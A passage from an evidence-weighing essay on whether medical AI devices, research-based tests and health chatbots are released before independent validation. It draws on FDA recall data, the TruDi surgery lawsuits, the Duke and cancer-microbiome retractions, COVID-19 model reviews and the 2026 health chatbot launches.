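| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events | Units affected |
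|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

External validation might have caught some of the diagnostic errors in the first row, but probably not the 27 physical and biochemical hazards, which have little to do with how well a model works on new patients.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues write that this is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, which could suggest haste, but the comparison is hard to check. They cite *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, in which Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices of all kinds. Dubin and colleagues report recalls over periods of two to 12 years and don't state what share came in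 the first year. Follow-up time also differed. Every device in the older study had at least two years on the market, whereas a device cleared in early 2024 could enter Lee and colleagues' count only if it was recalled early.

Their estimate of how many devices stay free of recalls is more useful, because it allows for devices that have been on sale only briefly. By that estimate, companies recall 3.4% of AI devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and another 1.7% over the two years after that. The risk in the first year is therefore more than twice the yearly risk in the second and third. We would expect early recalls from companies that rush, but also from careful ones, because users discover design faults when they start using a device and manufacturers tend to watch new products closely.

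One of Lee and colleagues' charts also has a category for recalls that began before the device was cleared. These recalls probably concern older versions of the product, or parts it shares with other products, so they can't result from releasing the new version too soon.

The finding on early recalls concerns how soon recalls happen, not how many devices are recalled. Reuters misread it as twice the recall rate of similar devices in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), an investigation of AI device safety. Overall, recalls don't seem unusually common among AI devices. Lee and colleagues' estimates add up to 8.2% of devices recalled within five years. Dubin and colleagues put the risk for all 510(k) devices at 12.6% within nine years, which would be about 7% within five years if the risk were constant. A newer count, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery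 Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), found that companies had recalled 11.1% of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, with a median follow-up of 9.6 years.

### Why public companies have more recalls

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. A large gap remained after Lee and colleagues adjusted for validation, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The odds of a recall (recalled devices divided by other devices) were 5.9 times as high for public companies as for private ones. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.4 to 14.6. Leaving the adjustments aside, this odds ratio would mean that public companies recalled about 10% of their devices and private companies about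 2%.

Lee and colleagues write that the link "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches" and call for further study. Several other explanations are at least as plausible.

Public companies may have more recalls partly because they have more units in use. The study's totals work out to an average of about 10,500 units per recall for public companies and about 1,500 for private ones. A fault is more likely to be found when thousands of clinics use a device than when a few dozen do. Dubin and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers had adjusted for heavier use, and Lee and colleagues didn't either.

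Large companies also tend to have departments that collect complaints and file recalls. A start-up might fix the same fault in a routine update without labelling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out such updates. More recalls can therefore reflect better monitoring. Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall. Products that need premarket approval, such as pacemakers, are riskier to begin with and more often have to undergo further studies and monitoring afterwards, so it would be wrong to infer from these figures that the clinical studies behind the approvals make devices dangerous.

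The type of product may matter even more. Among the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, companies had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjustment for other characteristics, the hazard of recall (the risk at a given moment that a company will recall a device it hasn't yet recalled) was 4.45 times as high for combined devices. Many of the large public companies make scanners and monitors, while many start-ups sell only software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, and Ren and colleagues didn't examine company type, so nobody knows how much of the gap between public and private companies would remain after adjustment for hardware.

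The way Lee and colleagues count events also exaggerates the gap, though probably not by much. Some devices were recalled many times, and one fault in software shared by ten scanner models can produce ten events. The odds ratio implies that public companies made about 52 of the 60 recalled devices, or 87%, which isn't far below their 91.8% share of events. But shared faults could also inflate the odds ratio, because ten models with the same fault count as ten recalled devices.

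Investors may push companies to launch early whether or not those companies have competitors. Shareholders can press a company with no rivals to launch before the end of the quarter, and venture capitalists can press a private start-up. To test the effect of competition, researchers would need to know how many companies sold similar products, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure.

Ren and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether crowded fields have more recalls. Companies had recalled 4.3% of the AI devices in radiology, the most crowded field, and 6.2% of those in all other fields combined. After adjustment, the hazard of recall in radiology was 1.52 times that in the comparison specialty, but it could be lower, since the plausible range was 0.84 to 5.20. Radiology devices already had many recalls before the current growth in AI. Dubin and colleagues found that companies had recalled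 16.1% of the radiology devices authorized from 2008 to 2017, compared with 10.7% of orthopedic devices.

### Recalls and missing validation

The link between recalls and missing validation bears more directly on whether companies skip testing. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on retrospective data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. By this measure, the more demanding prospective trials showed no visible advantage over retrospective testing.

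Products without reported validation accounted for 40% of recalls at private companies, 77.7% at established public companies and 96.9% at smaller public companies. Small public companies have shareholders to please and less money for trials than large ones, so investor pressure and cost could each explain the pattern. But the private companies' 40% is only about six of roughly 15 recalls, and a single device with many recalls could change the figures considerably.

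These percentages leave out the 890 devices without recalls, so they can't show how often companies validate their products. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, took them to mean that public companies validate less often than private ones. But public companies might validate most of their products and still have many recalls among the unvalidated ones.

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, gave MedTech Dive an explanation other than investor pressure. He said of clinical studies that "it's not required, and so people don't do it", and he also linked the difference between public and private companies to the 510(k) route. The lack of a legal requirement could explain a shortage of testing across the industry, but it doesn't easily explain a difference between types of company, since nearly all AI devices go through the same route.

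Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between recalls and missing evidence. The two studies compare as follows, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Missing evidence | Odds 2.8 times as high with no reported validation (1.6–4.7) | Hazard 1.39 times as high when documents didn't say whether there was a clinical study (0.84–3.52) |
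| Public company | Odds 5.9 times as high (2.4–14.6) | Not examined |
| Hardware combined with software | Not examined | Hazard 4.45 times as high (1.92–10.66) |

Before adjustment, Ren and colleagues found recalls about three times as common among devices without a clinical study as among devices with one, a result similar to Lee and colleagues'. Most of that difference disappeared in their model, for which they considered more than 30 characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined hardware and software and had no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall in the first year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one, and 5.4% if the documents didn't say whether there was one.

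The range of 0.84 to 3.52 is consistent with no effect. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe missing information as one of the most significant factors. They counted a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

The model could also underestimate a real effect. It shrinks weak associations toward zero to limit the influence of chance patterns. It also adjusts for problems that users or manufacturers reported after launch. If poor testing leads to such problems and they lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of poor testing's effect. The true effect of missing evidence may therefore lie between the two studies' estimates.

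Better testing would not have prevented all of these recalls, and external validation would have prevented even fewer. The most common reported problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people didn't use the device as the manufacturer expected. Faulty software operation affected 11 and wrong output 10. A company can run its model on another hospital's stored records without learning that staff misread the display. To find that out, it has to watch people use the product.

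### What injury reports can show

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must notify the FDA of certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Patients and doctors may also send reports. The agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. It contains early warnings that are absent from recall records, but the reports are unconfirmed and often incomplete.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices. None gave the location of the event, 73% didn't say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. The reporter's occupation and the date were missing much more often than in reports on medical devices in general. These gaps are a serious problem because an AI product's accuracy can depend on where it is used and who uses it.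 The database listed two of the events as deaths, but neither report gave any reason to blame the device.

Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood sugar monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but their breakdown by product type gives about 82% for the four largest groups. The reports are highly concentrated by either figure. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are bad, since their makers may report problems more diligently. Without knowing how often people use each product, nobody can compare their safety.

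Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's AI list. Of these, 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One was a complaint that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabeled fetal structures. That is the kind of error that external validation is meant to find. The report didn't mention patient harm, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report didn't indicate a safety issue.

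At least 16 other reports stated that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, and that some of the others came from problems displaying data, not from the AI. It declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders cannot verify its account.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events.

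The later reports include injuries to at least 10 patients, dating from late 2021 to November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. One patient reportedly leaked spinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury.

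Whether the rise from eight reports to 100 is alarming depends on how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi, a number the FDA's database doesn't include. The next table combines the real report counts with invented numbers of operations.

| | Before AI | After AI, if use grew greatly | After AI, if use grew little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (invented) | 4,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |
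| Reports per 1,000 operations | 2 | 2 | 12.5 |

In the middle column, the system is exactly as safe as before, and in the last column, it produces reports about six times as often. The real numbers could be close to either. The period after AI was also longer, about four years instead of three, but this explains only a small part of the increase.

Reporting habits can also change. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which used the same database to study a treatment for high blood pressure, lists "stimulated reporting" as a limitation, since publicity or other prompting can lead people to report more. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Comparisons will become even harder now that lawyers are looking for clients. The law firm Morgan & Morgan, for example, tells patients who had complications after sinus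 surgery how to check whether their surgeon used TruDi.

A higher rate of reports per operation still wouldn't prove that the AI was responsible. Acclarent's new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved errors in showing where an instrument was, which was the system's basic function before 2021, so a fault in the older part of the system could have produced the same reports. But the AI could have contributed if adding it disrupted the rest of the software or led surgeons to trust the display more.

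The recall record supports part of the case against TruDi's software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a recall of 141 units that Acclarent began in September 2023. Certain versions of the software showed the tip of one type of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place on the screen. Acclarent warned that this could lead to longer surgery, a spinal fluid leak, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. It told hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed corrected software.

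The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", so a change to TruDi's software did produce a dangerous error in the position of an instrument. However, the entry doesn't mention AI, and it lists the product under an application from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the new feature. It doesn't report any injuries from the error.

The fault in Acclarent's software update is a poor example of missing external validation. A technician could probably have found it by touching the curette to a known point on a model of a head and checking its position on the screen. If Acclarent released the update too quickly, it neglected basic testing of the software with each instrument, which doesn't require patients.

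### The lawsuits over TruDi

Both patients who had strokes sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough had hers in May 2023. Both operations used a balloon to widen the sinus openings, and the 2023 recall concerned a curette, so the recall doesn't directly explain either injury. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases can't be used to separate the effects of the software from those of the way he worked.

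Fernihough's suit alleges haste most directly. It alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", and that the surgeon, a paid consultant to the company, warned of unresolved problems. It alleges that Acclarent then "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market" and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The FDA's recall entry leaves this unclear, because it lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer" but links the product to an original application by another company, Biosense Webster. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning. His lawyer said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the continuing litigation, and the former president didn't respond to Reuters.

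An 80% goal is hard to judge without knowing what the company was measuring. It would be alarming if it meant the system could show an instrument in the wrong place one time in five, but less so if it referred to automatic labels that a surgeon checks before the operation.

If the allegations are true, Acclarent wanted something new to advertise, which is a common way to compete for customers. But the parts of the suit that Reuters reported don't name a rival that Acclarent feared, and a company with no rivals might also add AI to persuade hospitals to replace an older system. Internal emails about a competitor's launch date would be much stronger evidence of a race than the word "rush" in a complaint.

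Such documents are difficult to get. In 2023 a patient who blamed AI in an Acclarent balloon system for her injuries tried to obtain evidence before suing, according to *AI Litigation Update*, a newsletter from the law firm Manatt. A Texas court decided that the company didn't have to produce a representative to testify at that stage, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Texas Court*. Ralph's lawyers filed a motion in January 2025 to make the surgeon, who was not a party to her suit, hand over evidence, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026).

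Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in what appears to be Fernihough's case to resolve their continuing dispute over evidence without the court's help. Neither court appears to have ruled since then on whether TruDi caused the strokes. Court orders keep some of the material in both cases confidential. In the two-company example, this lowers the exposure penalty, because a company that rushes a product has less to fear if patients struggle to obtain its records and can't publish what they find.

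## What do retracted papers and the pandemic models show about work done in a hurry?

Court orders have kept some of the evidence about TruDi from the public. Other medical products are based on published research, which outsiders can check if the researchers release their data. But a flawed paper can become the basis of a product before anyone checks it. Its authors apply for a patent, start a company or begin a trial, while other teams reuse the data and cite the results, so the finding looks better supported than it is. Journals often take years to retract, or withdraw, a paper. A retraction removes evidence for a product based on the paper but doesn't prove that the product fails.

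### The Duke cancer tests

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University described a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They started with laboratory-grown cancer cells whose response to each drug was known. For each drug, they chose the most sensitive and most resistant cells, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and built a model from those genes. The model then used gene activity in a patient's tumor to predict whether the drug would help.

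Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians to check it. Their paper, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009), describes a series of simple mistakes. In the data for doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped on the training cells. Even a cell line named for its resistance to the drug was in the sensitive group. A model that learns reversed labels well will recommend the drug to the patients it is least likely to help. The test data also contained duplicates. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once labelled sensitive and three times resistant.

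By then, Duke was already using the tests to choose treatments in three clinical trials. The figures below come from the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the report of an official inquiry.

| Trial | Drugs whose tests guided treatment | Patients planned | Patients enrolled by July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | 270 | 56 |
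| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | 117 | 24 |

The Duke team had reported testing the cisplatin model on ovarian cancer, but not on lung tumors, before using it for patients with lung cancer. In March 2008 Potti wrote in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to sort patients with the pemetrexed test. The trial that sorted patients this way had opened five months earlier. All the drugs were standard treatments, so the danger was that a patient would get the less suitable one.

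Baggerly and Coombes first wrote to the Duke team in November 2006 and published their objections a year later. Potti and Nevins replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust". Duke didn't suspend the trials until October 2009, after the National Cancer Institute (NCI), a federal agency that funds cancer research, raised concerns. The university appointed two outside statisticians to review the work, but its leaders didn't pass on Baggerly's report of further errors because they feared it would "bias" the review. The reviewers judged the approach viable, and the trials resumed in early 2010. That October, Duke told the NCI that data used to confirm the cisplatin test were corrupt. With the correct data, the test's predictions were no longer linked to the cells' response to the drug. Duke ended the last trial in February 2011, a month after *Nature Medicine* retracted the original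 paper and more than four years after Baggerly and Coombes first wrote to the team.

Some of the investigators held a patent on the tests they were evaluating, or had financial ties to two companies set up early on to market them, and they hadn't disclosed all of these interests. These interests gave them a financial reason to move quickly whether or not another company was developing a similar test.

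The inquiry puts much of the blame on weak oversight. Duke's genomics institute ran the trials outside the cancer center's usual system of checks, which the Institute of Medicine concluded would have prevented many of the problems or caught them early. Duke's ethics board also believed that the FDA didn't regard computational models as devices. According to the inquiry, an FDA review would probably have uncovered some of the validation problems. This supports the explanation that companies and universities skip tests when nobody requires them.

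The NCI's handling of another Duke test, which predicted the course of lung cancer, also supports that explanation. The agency worried that differences between laboratory batches might affect the results, so it refused to let the test guide treatment in a trial it was reviewing. When it later obtained the data and code, it found the model was unstable. The developers had much the same incentives as in the other trials, but the NCI, as funder, had insisted on a safer design.

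Haste only partly explains the retracted papers, because some of the data were false. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) reports that Potti included false research data in federally funded work. Grens's *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct* reports that the finding covered six grant applications and nine retracted papers. More time might not have prevented the falsification. If independent researchers had tested the model on new patients, with the model fixed in advance, they probably would have found that its predictions didn't work.

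### The cancer microbe paper and Micronoma

In March 2020 *Nature* published a study by Greg Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego, who reported that different cancers contain different mixtures of microbes. They analyzed genetic data from 17,625 samples covering 33 types of cancer and trained models to tell the types apart. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. Some worked on microbial DNA in blood, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

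In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the data and found two major errors. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments. Poore and colleagues discarded the fragments already matched to the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. But this step missed more than a million human fragments per sample, on average, and some of the microbial genomes in the database contained stray human DNA. The software therefore counted human fragments as bacteria. The table shows the average number of fragments per bladder cancer sample that each team attributed to three types of bacteria.

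| Bacteria | 2020 paper | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The other error arose during normalization, a step meant to remove differences caused by laboratories and equipment. It gave some cancers distinctive values even for microbes that nobody had detected in them. One of these microbes was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp, as Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, pointed out to Retraction Watch. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any fragments matching it. After normalization, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same unusual value for the virus, though the sample with the matching fragments wasn't among the 79. The virus became the most important clue in one of the models.

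To see how much this error mattered, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, which left a model nothing to learn from. When they replaced the zeros with the normalized values from the *Nature* study and trained models for 32 cancers, median sensitivity was 94% and median specificity was 90%. Testing on held-back samples wouldn't expose such an error if the same normalization had already altered those samples. To expose it, someone would have to collect blood from new patients and process it without knowing who had cancer.

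In February 2024 Knight's group defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They found human DNA in only about 1% of the microbial genomes in their database, and their models did about as well after they removed every affected group of microbes. They also argued that the counts had fallen mainly because the critics filtered out human fragments using a more complete human genome, which hadn't been available for the original study. The critics had re-analyzed only three types of cancer, and Knight's group reported finding microbial differences between them even in the critics' figures.

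*Nature* retracted the paper with all the authors' agreement in June 2024, more than four years after publishing it and about eight months after the critique. According to the editors' notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers had confirmed that "some of the findings" were affected and that the evidence no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. A later analysis of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, also found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. Scientists still disagree about the normalization. Salzberg's *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025) answers two researchers who argue that a sound method can produce values of this kind.

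By the time of the retraction, a company had been working on the idea for almost four years. TechNewsLit (2020) reported in August 2020 that Micronoma, a new company with Poore among its scientific founders, was licensing the university's discoveries to develop blood tests for cancer. Knight also co-founded it. In January 2023 the FDA gave the company's lung cancer test a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the development and review of promising devices but doesn't authorize their sale. Micronoma announced that the test had "proven effectiveness". According to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*, the company had raised $17.5 million by August 2023, and the criticism hadn't changed its plans.

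The retraction shows that a founding paper can attract investors and a favorable FDA designation before anyone has found its errors. It doesn't show that Micronoma's lung test is inaccurate, since the company may have developed it with other data. Knight and Poore had a financial reason to defend their findings, but their defense may have been sincere. There is little sign that commercial competition caused the errors. Filtering out too little human DNA and misapplying a normalization program are mistakes that an academic team with no company could easily make.

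Other academics built on the same errors in more than a dozen studies that reused the data. One of these studies predicted cancer patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin explain in *Retraction Note* that they withdrew it after re-analyzing their data and failing to reproduce the results. The withdrawal came in 2025, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review of research on microbes and bowel cancer.

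### Models trained on patients who may not exist

The *Nature* study at least used samples from real patients. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, whose patients may be invented. Both are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where people share data and practice machine learning. Neither comes with information on when, where, why or how it was collected. Even so, Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had used one of them to build a prediction model, and 86 review articles that cited those models.

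The datasets also don't look like hospital records. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that they contain thousands of duplicated patient entries and very few missing values. A model trained on such data can still do well in an internal test, because some of the held-back entries may be copies of training entries. A test on a real hospital's patients would probably reveal the problem quickly.

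A few of the models seem to have reached patients. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three, and a medical device patent cited a model that may be one of those three. According to Retraction Watch, one research team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another claimed to have diagnosed a stroke, and a third was introducing its model at a local heart clinic. These are probably the same three models that Gibson and colleagues found. If so, the evidence is mostly the researchers' own statements, and nobody has shown how many patients were involved or whether any were harmed. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers had turned 11 more models into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke risk calculators were still online.

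Journals have been slow to respond. QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works, counted seven retractions among the 125 studies by July 10, 2026. When Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author defended the data by listing 25 other articles based on the same dataset. The journal, *Scientific Reports*, retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors couldn't establish where the data came from or whether they were accurate.

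Gibson and Barnett then found a worse example. A December 2025 paper in the same journal described a model for detecting strokes from people's faces in real time. Its training images included people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that isn't caused by a stroke, and photographs of Sylvester Stallone and Angelina Jolie. The journal retracted the paper in June 2026. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Barnett had told Kaggle that the images were "scientific nonsense", but the company removed them only after a dental journal complained that some were its property. The original stroke dataset remained online. In July, researchers justified using it in a new preprint by saying that more than 100 articles already had, a figure they took from the work exposing the dataset.

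Gibson and Barnett blame pressure to publish, along with Kaggle's rankings and badges for people who upload popular data. These incentives reward producing many papers quickly, and downloading a table takes less time than getting permission to use hospital records. But the researchers weren't necessarily short of time. Barnett recognized the celebrities by scrolling through the pictures, which a careful author could have done in minutes. Most of these authors also weren't competing for customers. Even the patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California.

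### The rush to build COVID-19 models

The pandemic created severe time pressure that had little to do with sales. Doctors needed to know which patients had the virus and which would become critically ill, and thousands of researchers tried to help. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* mentions more than 1,000 papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays alone.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed the models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which the *BMJ* first published in April 2020 and updated as research accumulated. The last update covered 731 models and tests of models, of which 606 predicted who would catch the disease or how it would progress. The reviewers judged 545 of the 606 (90%) to have a high risk of bias, meaning that faults in the study could make the model look more accurate than it was. They considered only seven models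 potentially useful.

The most common fault was too little data, which affected 67% of the 606. With few deaths to learn from, a model easily overfits. Some teams also left out patients who were still in the hospital when the study ended. That removes people with long illnesses and leaves too many who died or recovered quickly, so the predicted risks are wrong for new patients. Models also performed worse on data from outside the original study. In the studies with a low risk of bias, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for new models and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external tests.

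Models that used scans did even worse. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212. They kept 415 after an initial screening and 62 after a basic quality check. None of the models in those 62 papers was fit for clinical use.

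Many of the problems came from public image collections. Hospitals had few COVID-19 scans to share early in the pandemic, so researchers took scans of infected patients from one collection and scans of other people from another. One popular source of comparison images contained only children aged one to five, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could get an excellent score by distinguishing children from adults. People also merged existing collections and released them under new names. A researcher who downloaded two of these could unknowingly train and test a model on the same image.

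Prediction studies were already poor before the pandemic. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) reports a high risk of bias in 87% of the analyses in papers from 2018 and 2019. That is almost the same as the 90% in the COVID-19 review, which used the same assessment method. The two reviews covered different kinds of models, so the comparison could hide a small effect of haste. Still, the pandemic seems to have produced many more weak models without making the typical one much worse. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures is better evidence that racing lowers quality, because they could compare similar projects under more and less pressure.

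Hospitals also used existing products on COVID-19 patients before anyone had tested the products for that disease. In April 2020 STAT reported that dozens of American hospitals were using Epic's deterioration score, which Epic had developed before the virus existed, to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill. Many were still trying to find out whether it worked for these patients. Most of the hospitals already had the software in their record systems and had an urgent reason to try it. The decision to use it was largely theirs, so the case is stronger evidence about urgency and convenience than about competition between Epic and its rivals.

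The score worked about as well on COVID-19 patients as on other patients. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 392 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, in 103 of which the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUC was 0.79, in line with Epic's own figure and the other independent studies. The hospitals couldn't have known this when they started using the score, and one hospital's result didn't guarantee the same accuracy elsewhere. But the 392 stays all began between March and May 2020, so even in an emergency, a large hospital could collect enough cases for a first test within about three months.

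## Are chatbots and AI note-takers being released before they are independently tested?

A hospital can check a risk score by comparing it with what happened to its patients. Generative AI, which writes text, is harder to check because experts can disagree about whether a note or an answer is right. Companies now offer several kinds for medical use. AI scribes record a visit and draft the doctor's note. Question-answering services such as OpenEvidence let doctors search medical research in ordinary language. Health versions of general chatbots answer patients directly and can read their medical records. All run on large language models, which learn to write from huge collections of text.

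Companies released the best-documented of these products before any outsider had published a thorough test of them. AI note-takers, or scribes, were already in thousands of health facilities when the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published its study of them. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls that study the first rigorous evidence on scribes. Independent researchers first tested OpenAI's health chatbot within days of its launch, but the results came out six weeks later.

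### Why most of them avoid device review

The legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use, so a company's description of its product can affect whether it counts as one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the chatbot as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also says that physicians helped shape how urgently it tells people to see a clinician. That is close to triage, or sorting patients by how quickly they need care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) argue that such chatbots work as triage tools whatever the disclaimer, because people with emergencies will use them. But Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox Business that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation, according to Gizmodo.

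AI scribes avoid review because software that only handles records and paperwork generally falls outside the legal definition of a device, even though a wrong allergy in a note can hurt a patient later. Services for doctors may qualify for the exemption for software that advises clinicians, but a chatbot for patients can't use that exemption, so whether it is regulated as a device depends on its stated purpose.

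### The launches of 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Four days later Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and patients. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic timed its announcement to the start of the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference, a large annual meeting of health companies and investors. By mid-March, Microsoft had Copilot Health and Amazon had Health AI, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

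The table shows the test results that OpenAI and Anthropic presented with their releases.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Evidence presented | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 7 | ChatGPT Health, for a small group of early users | Evaluation with HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of health conversations; feedback from more than 260 physicians | OpenAI and physicians working with it |
| January 11 | Claude for Healthcare | Scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on medical calculations and simulated clinical tasks; honesty tests | Anthropic, partly with a test designed at Stanford |
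| May | GPT-5.5 Instant, for all free ChatGPT users | Health benchmarks; physicians' reviews of 3,500 responses, published in June | OpenAI and physicians working with it |
| July 23 | Health in ChatGPT, for US adults | A harder version of HealthBench; testing by physicians before release | OpenAI and physicians working with it |

None of these announcements reported a test by an independent group or a study of patients. Anthropic argued that simulations of medical tasks correlate most closely with real-world usefulness, but it didn't report a trial in a clinic.

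OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares its models' answers to representative health questions with answers by physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. OpenAI also reported that the share of health responses its monitoring software flagged for possible factual problems had fallen by 71% in two months, but it didn't give the starting rate. The fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, which would mean very different things for users. OpenAI itself chose the conversations, the criteria and which results to publish.

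These launches look more like a race than anything else in clinical AI does, but the conference may also explain their timing. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* presents Anthropic's announcement as following the one OpenAI made the week before. Anthropic can't have built its product in the four days between them, and the conference gave both companies a reason to choose early January.

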